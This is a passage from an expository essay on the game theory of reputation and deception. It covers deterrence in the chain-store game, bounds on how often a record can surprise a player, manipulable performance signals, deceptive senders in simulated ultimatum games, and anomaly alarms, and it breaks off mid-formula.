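Counting both types, the probability of a fight is r/b. The second-last competitor stays out if this exceeds b, that is, if r exceeds b². With n competitors left, the threshold for r is bⁿ. This pattern holds only if a fight costs the company less than it gains by deterring one competitor in the next round. Higher costs give different thresholds.

If k and c are equal, b is one half. With ten competitors left, the threshold is 1/1,024, so a reputation of 1 in 1,000 is enough to deter the next one. With 100 competitors at the start, the first 91 stay out even though there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company is the type they fear. The table shows what happens after that if the remaining competitors all enter and the company always fights.

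| Competitors left | Stays out if reputation is above | Reputation beforehand | Probability of a fight | Reputation after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,000 | no entry | 1/1,000 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 1/1,000 | 0.26 | 1/256 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 0.5 | 1/128 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 1/128 | 0.5 | 1/64 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the rows left out, each fight again doubles the reputation. It takes eight consecutive fights to raise it from 1 in 1,000 to one half. Competitors learn even less from fights earlier in the game. With 11 or more competitors left, a normal company with a reputation of 1 in 1,000 would be certain to fight, so a competitor who entered to test it would face a fight and learn nothing.

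An opponent with a long future may be very likely to fight the next challenger but very unlikely to be tough by nature, so the player should judge the two separately. While that future lasts, a record of fights supports the prediction that the opponent will fight again. As the end approaches, an opponent that isn't tough by nature loses its reason to fight, and only the small probability that the opponent is tough still supports the threat.

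The same separation applies to the waiting adversary, who is reliable on small deals for reasons that will stop applying. The two models are nearly the same, with honest partners in place of tough companies. In the partner example, the player accepts the deal worth 2 if the probability of honesty is at least 1/8, the deal worth 4 if it is at least 1/4, and the deal worth 8 if it is at least 1/2. The required probability rises as fewer deals remain.

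An opponent may also be able to choose which type to imitate. Pei (2023) models senders who differ in how much they mind lying and finds that they prefer to imitate common types, because a reputation for being a common type takes fewer periods to build. They also prefer to imitate types that mind lying more. These preferences conflict if the types that mind lying most are rare, so the player can't assume that a false record will look ordinary or that it will look unusually honest.

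### How often a record can surprise the player

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that a player can only be surprised a limited number of times by an opponent who always acts as some committed type would. The proof needs little more than Bayes' rule. Suppose a player starts with a 1% probability that their partner is the type who always delivers. After each delivery, the player divides that probability by the probability they had given to a delivery. If they had thought a delivery at most 50% likely, the probability of the committed type at least doubles.

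Six such surprises would raise it from 1% to at least 64%. A seventh would take it above 100%, which is impossible, so there can be at most six. In general, the number of surprises is at most

log(prior probability of the committed type) / log(threshold for a surprise),

rounded down. The surprises can come at any time, and the bound does not depend on how long the record becomes. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) use similar reasoning for a patient player who makes announcements and may break their word. Each time the player keeps their word when others thought that an opportunist would probably break it, the probability of the honest type rises. This can happen only a bounded number of times, whatever equilibrium people are playing.

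A patient opponent can use the bound to calculate what a reputation is worth. In the chain-store game with b = 0.5, a competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 50%. If there are 100 competitors and the prior probability that the company is tough is 1%, a normal company that fights every entry will face at most six. If the company gains 1 from each deterred competitor and loses 0.5 in each fight, it earns at least 94 − 3 = 91 of a possible 100.

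The bound limits only how often the player can wrongly predict bad behaviour from an opponent who keeps behaving well. It doesn't imply that the opponent is probably the committed type. The number of surprises is small partly because the player comes to expect adversaries to deliver too, and an expected delivery barely raises the probability that the opponent is honest. In the four-deal example, the player is certain that the first deal will go well and learns nothing when it does.

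The bound also doesn't limit how much the player can lose in a betrayal. If honest partners never cheat, each adversary can betray the player only once, but it can do so when the stake is highest. A player who can't risk losing the largest stake needs protection besides the record, such as a deposit or a smaller deal.

### Records with blemishes

So far, a single cheat has been enough to identify an adversary. In practice, both good and bad records are harder to interpret, because honest people make mistakes and some well-meaning institutions slightly distort the truth. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, study a sender who is either strategic or follows a fixed rule that includes some lying. In one of their examples, a health agency warns the public about an infectious disease. The public wants to take precautions only when the risk is high, but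 a strategic agency always wants the public to take them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is high 30% of the time. An agency that follows the fixed rule always warns when the risk is high and also warns 40% of the time when it is low. The public later learns what the risk was. If the public is 96% sure that the agency follows the rule, and a strategic agency would always warn, then a false warning changes the probability to

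(0.96 × 0.4) / (0.96 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 1) = 0.91.

The agency has issued a false warning and lost five percentage points, because agencies of the more honest type issue false warnings too.

Mathevet and colleagues solve, partly by computer, for the equilibrium that is best for the sender. When the sender's reputation is very high, a strategic sender lies whenever it is useful, and the receiver still follows every recommendation. With the numbers above, the public is right to follow such an agency's warnings as long as it is at least 95% sure that the agency follows the rule. At lower reputations, a strategic sender mixes lies with the truth, and with rare exceptions it lies more often as its reputation improves. The receiver still trusts a sender with an excellent reputation because that sender is unlikely enough to be strategic.

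A sender who has lost a reputation for honesty by lying can sometimes regain it. Pei's *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) constructs equilibria in which even the type of sender who most dislikes lying sometimes lies. The other types lie for certain only when receivers are almost sure that the sender is the most honest type, and they can then rebuild their reputation by telling the truth again. The enemy in Sobel's model cannot do this, because a friend never lies, so one lie exposes the enemy. Forgiving occasional lapses is reasonable when honest partners have them, but it also allows an adversary to betray and recover repeatedly.

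The player fares better in the long run. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that an opponent can't keep a false reputation forever when the player sees its actions only through noise. Mathevet and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the opponent eventually loses its reputation for being trustworthy.

The result follows from the opponent's incentives. If a strategic opponent acted like the committed type indefinitely, the player would come to expect good behaviour from both types and would attribute a single bad result to noise. The opponent would then lapse, because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. The two types must therefore keep behaving differently, and the difference will eventually show up in the record.

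The "eventually" in the theorem can mean a long time. Suppose honest partners deliver on time in 90% of deals. If an opportunist does so in only 70%, the player needs about 20 deals, on average, for the record to multiply the odds that the partner is an opportunist by 20. If the opportunist delivers on time in 88%, the same change takes about 1,400 deals. A patient opponent can collect most of the value of a false reputation before losing it, which is why Mathevet and colleagues say that behaviour in the very long run cannot determine the sender's overall payoff. The theorem is reassuring when the player will watch an institution for decades, but it is little help with a partner who needs a good record only until next year.

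### Results that the opponent can inflate

A player often sees only a summary of performance that the opponent can improve at some cost. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) analyses an investor who funds a startup. The startup knows whether it is worth investing in, but the investor does not. The investor watches a stream of results, such as subscription growth, and can end the funding permanently, but only at random times, which represent delays in reaching and carrying out a decision.

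Good startups produce results that average μ per unit of time, with random noise of size σ. Bad ones average zero unless they secretly boost their results. A bad startup can choose any boost from none to full, and a full boost makes its results look exactly like a good startup's. Boosting costs money in proportion to its size, but funding is worth more to the startup than even a full boost costs. The investor wants to stop funding a bad startup and keep funding a good one. The results don't directly affect the investor's earnings, so the investor uses them only as evidence of whether the startup is good.

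Ekmekci and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium in which both sides act on the current probability that the startup is bad. When the investor has a chance to stop, it does so if that probability is above a cutoff. An impatient startup never boosts. A patient one boosts only when its reputation is neither very good nor very bad, and it boosts most at the investor's cutoff. There, a small change in the investor's belief decides whether the startup survives the next opportunity to stop, whereas far from the cutoff, a slightly better reputation would make little difference to its funding for some time.

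This produces an odd pattern in the results that an investor should expect. Suppose good startups average 100, and consider three points as a patient startup's reputation gets worse:

| Probability that the startup is bad | Boost by a bad startup | Average result of a bad startup | Average result that the investor expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0 | 90 |
| 0.3 | none | 0 | 70 |
| 0.5 (the cutoff) | 80% | 80 | 90 |

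The numbers are invented, but the fall and rise match the theorem. As suspicion grows, expected performance falls, then recovers to a peak when the investor is about to withdraw, and falls again beyond that point. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies such as Theranos, Luckin Coffee and WeWork reported impressive revenue or growth not long before investors pulled out. The three cases fit the pattern, but they are a few selected famous collapses, so they do not test the model.

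A strong result near the cutoff is weak evidence, because by then a bad startup is almost as likely to produce one as a good startup is. The two types differ by 100 on average in the table's first row, but by only 20 in the last. An investor who judged every result by the standard of the early reports would be most reassured by the late ones, which are the least informative. A player should therefore ask what the opponent knew about when the player would decide, and give more weight to results from before the opponent knew a decision was near.

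The obvious remedy is to measure performance more precisely, but this can make matters worse. Ekmekci and colleagues measure precision by the ratio μ/σ. If a bad startup boosts by a fraction α of the full amount, the difference between the two types' average results, relative to the noise, is

(μ/σ) × (1 − α),

and the investor's rate of learning is proportional to its square. Suppose the ratio is 1 and the startup boosts by 20%, so that the product is 0.8. If the investor doubles the precision and the startup responds by boosting 80%, the product falls to 0.4 and the investor learns a quarter as fast. The startup has a reason to respond in this way, since precise results would otherwise expose it quickly.

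When the investor has frequent chances to stop, the startup's aggressive boosting removes the whole benefit of very precise measurement. As precision grows without limit, the investor's payoff falls back to what it would be with no information. The investor does better with intermediate precision. But if chances to stop are rare enough, the startup has less to fear and never boosts too aggressively, so greater precision comes close to revealing its type immediately. Slower decisions can therefore help the investor, because they make it less valuable for the startup to look good on any particular day.

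As the startup and the investor both become extremely patient, a bad startup boosts its results almost fully to keep its reputation, and the investor learns nothing useful from them. The investor would do better if it could promise not to use some future information against the startup, but it cannot make such a promise in this model.

These conclusions apply to results that the startup can alter at a bounded cost. They are no reason to avoid measuring precisely something that only a good startup could produce. They also assume that the startup knows how the investor will read the results. An investor who improves the measurement without telling the startup learns more until the startup finds out.

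### News that the opponent cannot touch

Evidence the opponent can't control works differently. Dilmé and Kolb add public news about the company's type at the end of every round of the chain-store game. The company can build a reputation by fighting, but it can't influence the news. If the company is normal, the news tends to reveal this over time, although it may be misleading in any one round.

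This gives competitors information directly and also weakens the normal company's reason to fight, because a fight costs the same but the reputation it builds fades. Without news, a patient company always deters every early competitor if the game is long enough, however small the company's initial reputation. Dilmé and Kolb find that, with news, this holds only if a fight costs no more than a certain limit. Above that limit, a company with a low enough initial reputation faces entry in the first round, however long the game is. If that company is normal, the expected share of rounds with entry approaches 100% as the game gets longer.

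The limit can be worked out from how long the reputation gained in a fight would last. Take b equal to one half. When the company's reputation is very small, a fight that competitors found just worth risking doubles its odds of being tough. News then begins to push the odds back down. The company is safe until they have halved, at which point the next competitor is willing to enter again. For a very patient company, deterrence survives if

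cost of a fight < value of one deterred competitor × average number of competitors deterred before the news undoes the fight.

Less patient companies give less weight to distant benefits, so their limit is lower. But the limit is finite even for a company with unlimited patience, because a fight leads to only a limited number of quiet rounds on average.

Dilmé and Kolb calculate the average time that the news takes from its informativeness. Let D be the average amount by which one round of news lowers the log-odds that a normal company is tough, using natural logarithms. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data distinguish one hypothesis from another. The average number of rounds until the odds fall far enough is

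(log(1/b) + average overshoot) / D,

where the overshoot is how far the last piece of news carries the log-odds past the point at which competitors return. Subtracting one gives the number of competitors deterred, because the competitor in the final round enters.

In the paper's numerical example, b is one half and a fight costs as much as deterring five competitors is worth. The news is a number drawn from a bell curve centred on 1 for a tough company and 0 for a normal one, with a standard deviation of 1.5, which makes D 0.22. The paper's bounds on the overshoot imply that a fight deters between 2.1 and 4.9 competitors on average, so it isn't worth its cost and full deterrence fails, though it would have succeeded without news. If the standard deviation were 3, D would be a quarter as large and a fight would deter more than 11 competitors on average, so deterrence would still work for a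 patient enough company.

A player can ask the same question about a suspiciously good record. If an adversary staged it, how long would the appearance last before independent evidence undermined it, and what could the adversary gain in that time? In the four-deal example, an adversary gives up 1 on the first deal to keep the chance of later ones. If former employees or other customers were likely to expose the adversary before the third deal, the adversary would have less to gain by waiting. More adversaries would then cheat early, on smaller stakes, so a delivery on the first deal would be better evidence of honesty. The prospect of outside information can therefore make the record more informative before any of that information arrives.

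On average, the news never makes competitors worse off, because they can still stay out. A normal company loses whenever the news ends full deterrence. If a competitor gains less by entering than the company gains from keeping it out, the company's losses exceed the competitors' gains. That matters to someone judging the whole market, but not to the player reading the record.

More informative news can sometimes help a company keep a false reputation. Suppose reports don't distinguish between kinds of bad news, and every bad report brings the next competitor in. A more detailed report could separate mild bad news from severe, with mild news leaving the company's reputation just high enough to keep that competitor out. The company would then be more likely to survive the next round, which can make fighting worthwhile for an impatient company when it wasn't before. Full deterrence survives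 when news is nearly uninformative and fails when news is informative enough, but some improvements in between can help the company.

The model also assumes that a tough company never gives in, so one concession proves that the company is normal. Dilmé and Kolb note that a tough type who occasionally gives in would need further analysis. Outside news also loses its advantages once a partner can influence it. A partner who learns that the player relies on certain former customers can pay those customers or treat them unusually well, which makes their reports as open to manipulation as the startup's results.

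## When the opponent reasons further than the player's model allows

In an equilibrium, the player knows how each type behaves. A real player has only a list of types and a guess about how each one behaves, and the opponent may not fit any of them. Applying Bayes' rule won't reveal this, because it only compares the listed types with one another, and one of them will usually end up most probable even if they all fit badly.

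Suppose the player thinks a partner is either honest and on time in 90% of deals, or an opportunist and on time in 50%. The real partner is on time in 75%. After 100 deals, 25 of them late, the odds have moved towards honesty by a factor of

(0.9/0.5)⁷⁵ × (0.1/0.5)²⁵ ≈ 47.

After 200 deals at the same rate, the factor is about 2,200, so the player becomes nearly certain that the partner is honest, which is false. Yet if a partner were on time in 90% of deals, fewer than one in 50,000 records of 100 deals would show 25 or more late ones. The honest type fits the record very badly, and the player favors it only because the opportunist type fits even worse.

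Here the mistake is an accident. An opponent who knows what is on the player's list can bring it about on purpose.

### A sender who poses as random

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulate such an opponent in 12 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing for that round.

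The receiver's list has three types of sender. One picks uniformly at random from the 11 possible offers. The other two want to keep more than a threshold of the unit, 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. Both open with offers near zero and raise them after a rejection, as long as they would still gain. None of the three considers what the receiver believes.

The receiver has a good plan against these senders. An opening offer near zero indicates a sender with a threshold, so the receiver rejects low offers to push the next ones up. Rejecting a random sender's offer can't affect later offers, so the receiver accepts whatever that sender proposes.

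The deceptive sender also has a threshold, but it can simulate how each offer would change the receiver's beliefs. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the threshold senders on the list would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. In the simulations, the receiver thought a random sender more likely than a threshold sender throughout the game. With a threshold of 0.1, the deceptive sender kept on average 40% more than the receiver expected, and with a threshold of 0.5, 70% more.

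Acting randomly is a good disguise because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so even a very mean sequence is as probable as a generous one.

Alon and colleagues describe each side by how many steps it can reason about the other. The listed senders don't model the receiver at all, the receiver models those senders, and the deceiver models the receiver. A receiver that could reason one step further would recognise this deceiver, but a sender one step beyond that could deceive that receiver too. They argue that every recursive model of this kind has this limit, because a player that fully represented a deeper opponent would have to represent itself from the outside.

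### An alarm for behaviour that fits no type

A player can notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of 11 offers, but only about one in 1.6 million of those sequences has every offer at 0.2 or less. A player who relies on Bayes' rule would miss how unusual such a run is, because the rule uses only the probability of the exact sequence. Checking the total of the offers would reveal it.

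Alon and colleagues have the receiver simulate 200 games for each type of sender on its list and compare them with the real game using two checks. One check uses the compression program gzip. Repetitive offers compress unusually well, so a sender who keeps making the same low offer doesn't look random. The other check compares the receiver's total earnings with the simulated totals. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game.

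Once the receiver has ruled out every type of sender in its model, it stops acting on its beliefs and rejects every further offer. This costs the receiver money too, but a sender that can simulate the receiver can predict it. The deceptive sender still poses as random, but it must now vary its offers and let the receiver earn close to what a random sender would have given. In the settings that Alon and colleagues illustrate, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's falls by more than 40%.

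The receiver gains less than that figure suggests. Without the alarm, it earns about 0.1 a round from a deceptive sender. Against a low-threshold deceiver, most alarm settings increase this and the best doubles it, though some reduce it. A high-threshold deceiver can't profit from offers good enough to pass, so the game usually breaks down early. Against this deceiver, the receiver earns more than 0.1 only with the mildest setting, although the sender also earns much less.

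The alarm also wrongly flags senders who really are random. Even mild settings reduce the receiver's average against them from about 0.5 a round to 0.4, and the strictest settings almost always end in a false alarm. If a setting lost 0.1 a round against random senders and gained 0.1 against deceivers, it would raise the receiver's overall average only where deceivers outnumbered random senders.

The same paper tests a second game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, whose entries are the row player's gains. The row player may know which one was picked, the column player doesn't, and neither sees any payoffs until the end.

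| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player who expects the column player to choose at random prefers the top row in Game 1 and the bottom row in Game 2. A column player who knows this can infer the game from the row and choose the column where they lose nothing. A row player who anticipates this inference therefore starts with the bottom row in Game 1. The column player concludes that this is Game 2, chooses the left column, and loses 4. The gap between the two players' rewards averages 7 points, and the largest possible gap in one round is 8.

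A column player that reasons one step further recognises the bottom row as a ruse and chooses the right column, which makes the row player lose 2. The row player can't conceive of an opponent who sees through the ruse, so it attributes these choices to noise and keeps losing.

In this game, Alon and colleagues test the alarm by giving it to the row player, who is the deceiver. When the column player's choices fit no type on the row player's list, the alarm protects the row player by making it stop deceiving and switch to the row with the best worst case. In Game 1 that is the top row, which an honest player would also have chosen. The column player's best reply is the middle column, and both sides earn zero.

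Alon and colleagues concede that an opponent who reasons more deeply can work around the alarm by predicting exactly when it will go off and staying just inside the limits. An earlier version, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), more bluntly calls the fallback "just another opponent structure" for deeper reasoners to manipulate. The case for using it anyway is that staying inside the limits reduces the opponent's gains. A sender who has to pass as random for 12 rounds must give the receiver roughly what a random sender would.

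That argument depends on the deceiver taking its profit gradually. The patient adversary in the four-deal example behaves exactly like an honest partner until the deal worth 8, and then cheats once. Neither check would find anything odd in the first three deals, and an alarm on the fourth would come too late. Alon and colleagues say the method still needs to handle last-minute betrayal.

### Correct averages and a wrong conclusion

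A player can also go wrong even with a complete list of types and accurate statistics about each. In *A Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2010) assume that a player knows how each type behaves on average across a group of situations, but not how it behaves in each one. The player then adopts the simplest theory consistent with those averages, that each type behaves the same way throughout the group.

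The working paper that preceded it, *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005), illustrates this with the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact. Suppose manipulative people slightly dislike looking others in the eye, and everyone else slightly enjoys it. When nothing is at stake, manipulative people look away. When they want something, they make eye contact like everyone else. Let a be the proportion of people who aren't manipulative and s the proportion of encounters with something at stake. Someone who knows only the averages will respond to eye contact by putting the probability that the other person isn't manipulative at

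a / (a + s(1 − a)).

That is higher than a. But everybody makes eye contact when something is at stake, so eye contact is no evidence and the right answer is still a.

The partner example works the same way if only 20% of small deals can lead to a large one. Adversaries deliver on those deals and cheat on the rest, where they can get only the 0.25. Their average delivery rate is therefore 20%, the same figure the naive player uses. A player who relies on this average also lowers their estimate to 0.23 after every delivery and loses money by trusting.

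Unlike the naive player's figure, which was out of date, this one stays accurate, so recounting deliveries doesn't help. The player has to look only at small deals where the partner knew a large one might follow, and every partner delivered in those.

Adversaries can keep this up as long as no more than two thirds of small deals can lead to a large one. If the share were higher, they would deliver too often on average for a delivery to win the player's trust. Within that limit, they collect 1 from every large deal they are offered, whereas in the ordinary equilibrium at this prior, mimicry earns them no more than the 0.25 they could get by cheating at once. Ettinger and Jehiel consider it a weakness of the ordinary equilibrium, as an account of deception, that the deceiver does not profit from deceiving.

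They compare the player to the young goats in a Grimm fairy tale, whose mother teaches them to recognise the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. These tests work on a wolf who doesn't know about them, but the goats turn him away twice and tell him why each time. He comes back with a soft voice and a whitened paw, and they let him in.

Psychologists call the underlying habit the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining what people do by their character and giving too little weight to their situation. In a 1977 experiment that Ettinger and Jehiel cite, some participants made up difficult quiz questions and others tried to answer them. The answerers thought themselves less able than the questioners, although the questioners had drawn on their own obscure knowledge.

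The theory, which Ettinger and Jehiel later tested in an experiment, takes the player's grouping of situations as given. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) describes explaining where such groupings come from as a next step for research. Their origin matters in practice because a player who also recorded the outcomes of large deals would find that 60% ended badly instead of the expected 23%, and would presumably start to group the small deals differently. The theory is most convincing when the player makes large deals too rarely to notice the difference, or relies on general statistics that others have collected.

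### Doing the opposite of what the evidence suggests

A player who fears deception may assume that a signal means the opposite of what it suggests. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) takes an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or by the much harder Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming lights campfires along the Huarong Road and waits there in ambush. Cao Cao sees the smoke, remembers the military maxim that "a show of force is best where you are weak", and decides that the fires are a bluff. He takes the Huarong Road and rides into the ambush.

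The fires were a truthful message, and they deceived Cao Cao because Kongming had predicted that Cao Cao would take them for a bluff. Cao Cao would have chosen the main road and escaped if he had either taken the fires at face value or suspected a double bluff. Each further step of reasoning switches him to the other road, so thinking further helps him only if he stops at a different point from the one Kongming expects. Kongming has the same problem, because an ambush planned for an enemy who suspects a bluff would have missed one who took the fires at face value.

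Before D-Day, the Allies placed a dummy army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais. The Germans concentrated their defences at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford points out that the Germans may simply have believed the deception, or may have suspected a trick but then wrongly concluded that the Allies expected them to suspect it and would land at Calais after all.

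In equilibrium, neither message would have had any effect, because the two sides' interests are opposed and the signals, like table talk in poker, take almost no resources to send. Crawford objects that such deceptions nevertheless happen and succeed.

Reversal is harder to justify in the partner example because, no matter how deeply the opponent reasons, mimicry can at most make a delivery worthless as evidence.

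The online post *Bets and updating* describes how an opponent can exploit both a player's willingness to bet and what the player learns from being offered a bet. A player thinks an election is a toss-up. A stranger offers to pay $20 if the first candidate wins, in return for $10 if the second does. At even chances this is worth $5 on average to the player, but someone who offers such a bet may well know something. A player who ignores that possibility will lose money to better-informed people, but one who adopts the stranger's implied odds after every five-cent offer will be very easy to fool.

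Suppose the stranger is one of two superintelligent predictors, Omega or Omicron, who both know how the election will turn out and how the player will respond. Omega mainly wants money, so it offers only bets that the player will accept and lose. Omicron mainly wants the player to hold false beliefs, so it offers only bets that the player will refuse and draw a false conclusion from.

| Player's habit | Who makes an offer | Result |
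|---|---|---|
| Accept bets that look good | Omega | the player loses money |
| Refuse, and move towards the stranger's odds | Omicron | the player's belief gets worse |
| Refuse, and leave the belief alone | neither | nothing happens |

The third habit seems absurd once an offer has arrived, because the player refuses a bet they still think is good. One reader replies that if the predictors are good enough, a player with this habit never receives an offer. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result that properly using evidence is at least as good on average as ignoring it. That result assumes the player knows the tamperer's strategy, but here the strategy depends on the player's habit.

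Another reader notes that bookmakers face a mild version of the problem every day. Some customers know more than they do, so the bookmakers restrict those customers to small stakes and use their bets to adjust the odds for everybody else. The bookmakers lose a little money to these customers in exchange for the information, and someone who wanted to mislead them would have to risk real money.

### A limit on what a clean record can prove

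A player can't list every way an opponent might be thinking further ahead. The player only needs to estimate the probability that an adversary would have produced the whole record the player has seen.

Suppose ten deals in a row go well and the player thinks each one halves the odds of an adversary. Multiplying gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1 in favour of honesty, and a prior of one half falls to 0.001. This assumes that an adversary decides afresh in each deal whether to behave. Now allow a 10% chance that an adversary would behave well throughout, for whatever reason. The probability of ten good deals from an adversary becomes

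0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101.

The evidence is then only about 9.9 to 1, and the prior of one half falls to 0.09.

| Good deals in a row | Probability of an adversary, if every deal halves the odds | With a 10% chance that an adversary always behaves well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.092 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.091 |

Nearly all the useful evidence arrives in the first five deals. If c is the chance that an adversary would behave well throughout, the likelihood ratio in favour of honesty can never exceed 1/c, however long the record. By the same rule, three deliveries in the four-deal example divide the odds that the opponent is adversarial by four, from 4:1 to 1:1, because a quarter of adversaries deliver on the first three deals.

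The cap also limits how much the player should risk based on a clean record. Trusting the opponent is worthwhile only if the odds of an adversary are below the gain divided by the loss. From a prior of one half, with c at 10%, those odds never fall below 0.1, so a clean record can't justify a deal on which the player could lose more than ten times what they could gain. To risk more, the player needs evidence that a patient adversary would find hard to produce, such as a large enough deposit.

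Choosing c is the difficult part. If a clean record reliably leads to a very profitable deal, most adversaries will be willing to make ten good deals first, and 10% is far too low. A player with many partners can check the figure roughly. Suppose half of 100 partners are adversaries. With c at 10%, about 55 partners should still have clean records after ten deals. If 95 do, adversaries are either much rarer or much more patient than the player thought, and the player can't tell which from the records alone.

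### A type that is not on the list

The cap deals with an adversary who looks exactly like an honest partner. For opponents who resemble no type on the list, the player can set aside some probability for a catch-all type.

The catch-all needs likelihoods like any other type. In the example of late deliveries, the player could give a prior of 1% to a partner whose on-time rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and divide the rest equally between the honest type and the opportunist. After 100 deals with 25 late ones, the catch-all has a probability of about 96%, whereas the player who left it out favours the honest type by 47 to 1. Even a small prior on the catch-all is enough when the listed types fit badly, and it does little harm when one of them fits well, because a type that spreads its probability over every possible record can't give much to any one of them.

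Spreading the probability this way also keeps the catch-all from justifying permanent suspicion, because even a very clever hidden adversary can't be highly likely to take every possible action.

The player also has to decide how to respond if the catch-all becomes probable. The random sender in the ultimatum game was in effect a catch-all, since it could account for any sequence of offers. The receiver accepted every offer from a sender it believed was random, so the deceiver posed as one. If the player responds to the catch-all with the most trust, an opponent will try to look as if it belongs there.

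Nobody seems to have a general, provably safe rule for handling such an opponent. In *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Milzman and Maity (2026) study contests in which one side hides how well it can manoeuvre and picks the best moment to reveal it. They restrict that side's strategies, partly because it is unclear what the other side should believe after a move that neither a more nor a less manoeuvrable opponent was supposed to make. They add that even with a rule for what to believe after every possible move, it isn't obvious how to show that an opponent couldn't exploit the rule.

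Too much suspicion also hurts the player. Suppose half of partners are adversaries, 10% of adversaries would behave well throughout, and the player has seen ten good deals. If trusting an adversary loses five times what trusting an honest partner gains, trusting earns 0.45 times that gain on average. A player who assumes that half of adversaries are patient will put the probability of an adversary at 0.33, well above the 0.17 at which trusting stops being worthwhile, and turn the deal down. If the loss is instead 20 times the gain, trusting is the mistake, and a player who ignores patient adversaries will make it, losing 0.92 times the gain on average.

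Reasoning further about an opponent can make a player too suspicious. *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) reports evidence that excessive reasoning about other minds leads to a paranoid-like over-reading of their actions. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues) models a buyer whose choices signal to a seller what the buyer wants. When both can reason about each other, the buyer distorts the signals and the two become sceptical of each other. A buyer with nothing to hide would then presumably find it harder to convince the seller.

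Mistaken suspicion is also harder to correct than mistaken trust, which a player will eventually discover by meeting an adversary. A player who refuses every large deal never sees how the partner would have behaved, so the estimate behind the refusals can stay wrong indefinitely.

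## Choosing a rule of response that is hard to exploit

A player with the correct posterior can still choose a poor rule for acting on it. In a single encounter that nobody anticipated, the player only has to compare the posterior with the decision threshold. But when partners know how the player responds to deliveries, that response affects who delivers. The player may then earn more by committing to a rule in advance, even if following it sometimes means making a decision that looks wrong at the time.

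### Trusting one delivery in four

In the partner example, suppose the player announces that a lottery will decide who gets the large deal, and that a partner who delivers on the small deal will win slightly less than a quarter of the time. Delivering is then worth slightly less to an adversary than the 0.25 from cheating at once, so every adversary cheats and only honest partners deliver. The player gains 1 from each honest partner who wins the lottery, which comes to an average of almost exactly

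(1 − p)/4.

In the equilibrium without commitment, the player earns 1 − 2p when p is below one half and nothing when it is above.

| Prior | Equilibrium payoff | Payoff from trusting a quarter | Advantage of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.175 | −0.225 |
| 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.138 | 0.038 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

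Commitment is better when (1 − p)/4 is greater than 1 − 2p, or when p is greater than 3/7. Its advantage peaks at 0.125 when p is one half, then shrinks as p rises because there are fewer honest partners to gain from.

Commitment helps most when the prior is at the decision threshold, which depends on the stakes. If the loss were nine times the gain, that prior would be 0.1, and commitment would be worth 0.225 there. The figure of a quarter is also specific to this example. If an adversary gained 0.5 by cheating on the small deal, the player could trust almost half of the partners who deliver.

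At a prior of 0.6, the player trusts about a quarter of deliveries with or without commitment. Two thirds of adversaries deliver in the equilibrium without commitment, but none deliver if the player commits to a slightly lower rate of trust. A delivery then proves that a partner is honest, so the player's posterior that the partner is adversarial is zero. The player must still turn away three in four partners who deliver, because adversaries would all deliver if they expected the player to trust everyone who did.

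The rule is sensitive to small errors. At a prior of 0.6, a player who trusts 24% of deliveries earns about 0.10 per encounter, but one who trusts 26% loses about 0.05 because every adversary then delivers. Trusting 20% is safer because it still deters adversaries who value the large deal at up to 1.25, and it earns 0.08. A low rate of trust also limits the damage if adversaries deliver against their own interests. If all of them did, a player who trusts a quarter of deliveries would lose 0.05 per encounter, while one who trusts every delivery would lose 0.2.

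### Responding less strongly to data that people can manipulate

Many decisions are a matter of degree, such as how high to rank a website or how much to lend. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a designer who scores people using data that they can manipulate. Each person has a natural action, which is what the data would show if nothing depended on them, and a gaming ability, which determines how much the person manipulates the data when there is something to gain. For a search engine, the natural action is a website's real relevance, and gaming ability is its owner's skill at search optimisation. The designer uses the rule

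score = β × data + a constant,

where β is the sensitivity of the score to the data. People respond so that

data = natural action + m × β × gaming ability,

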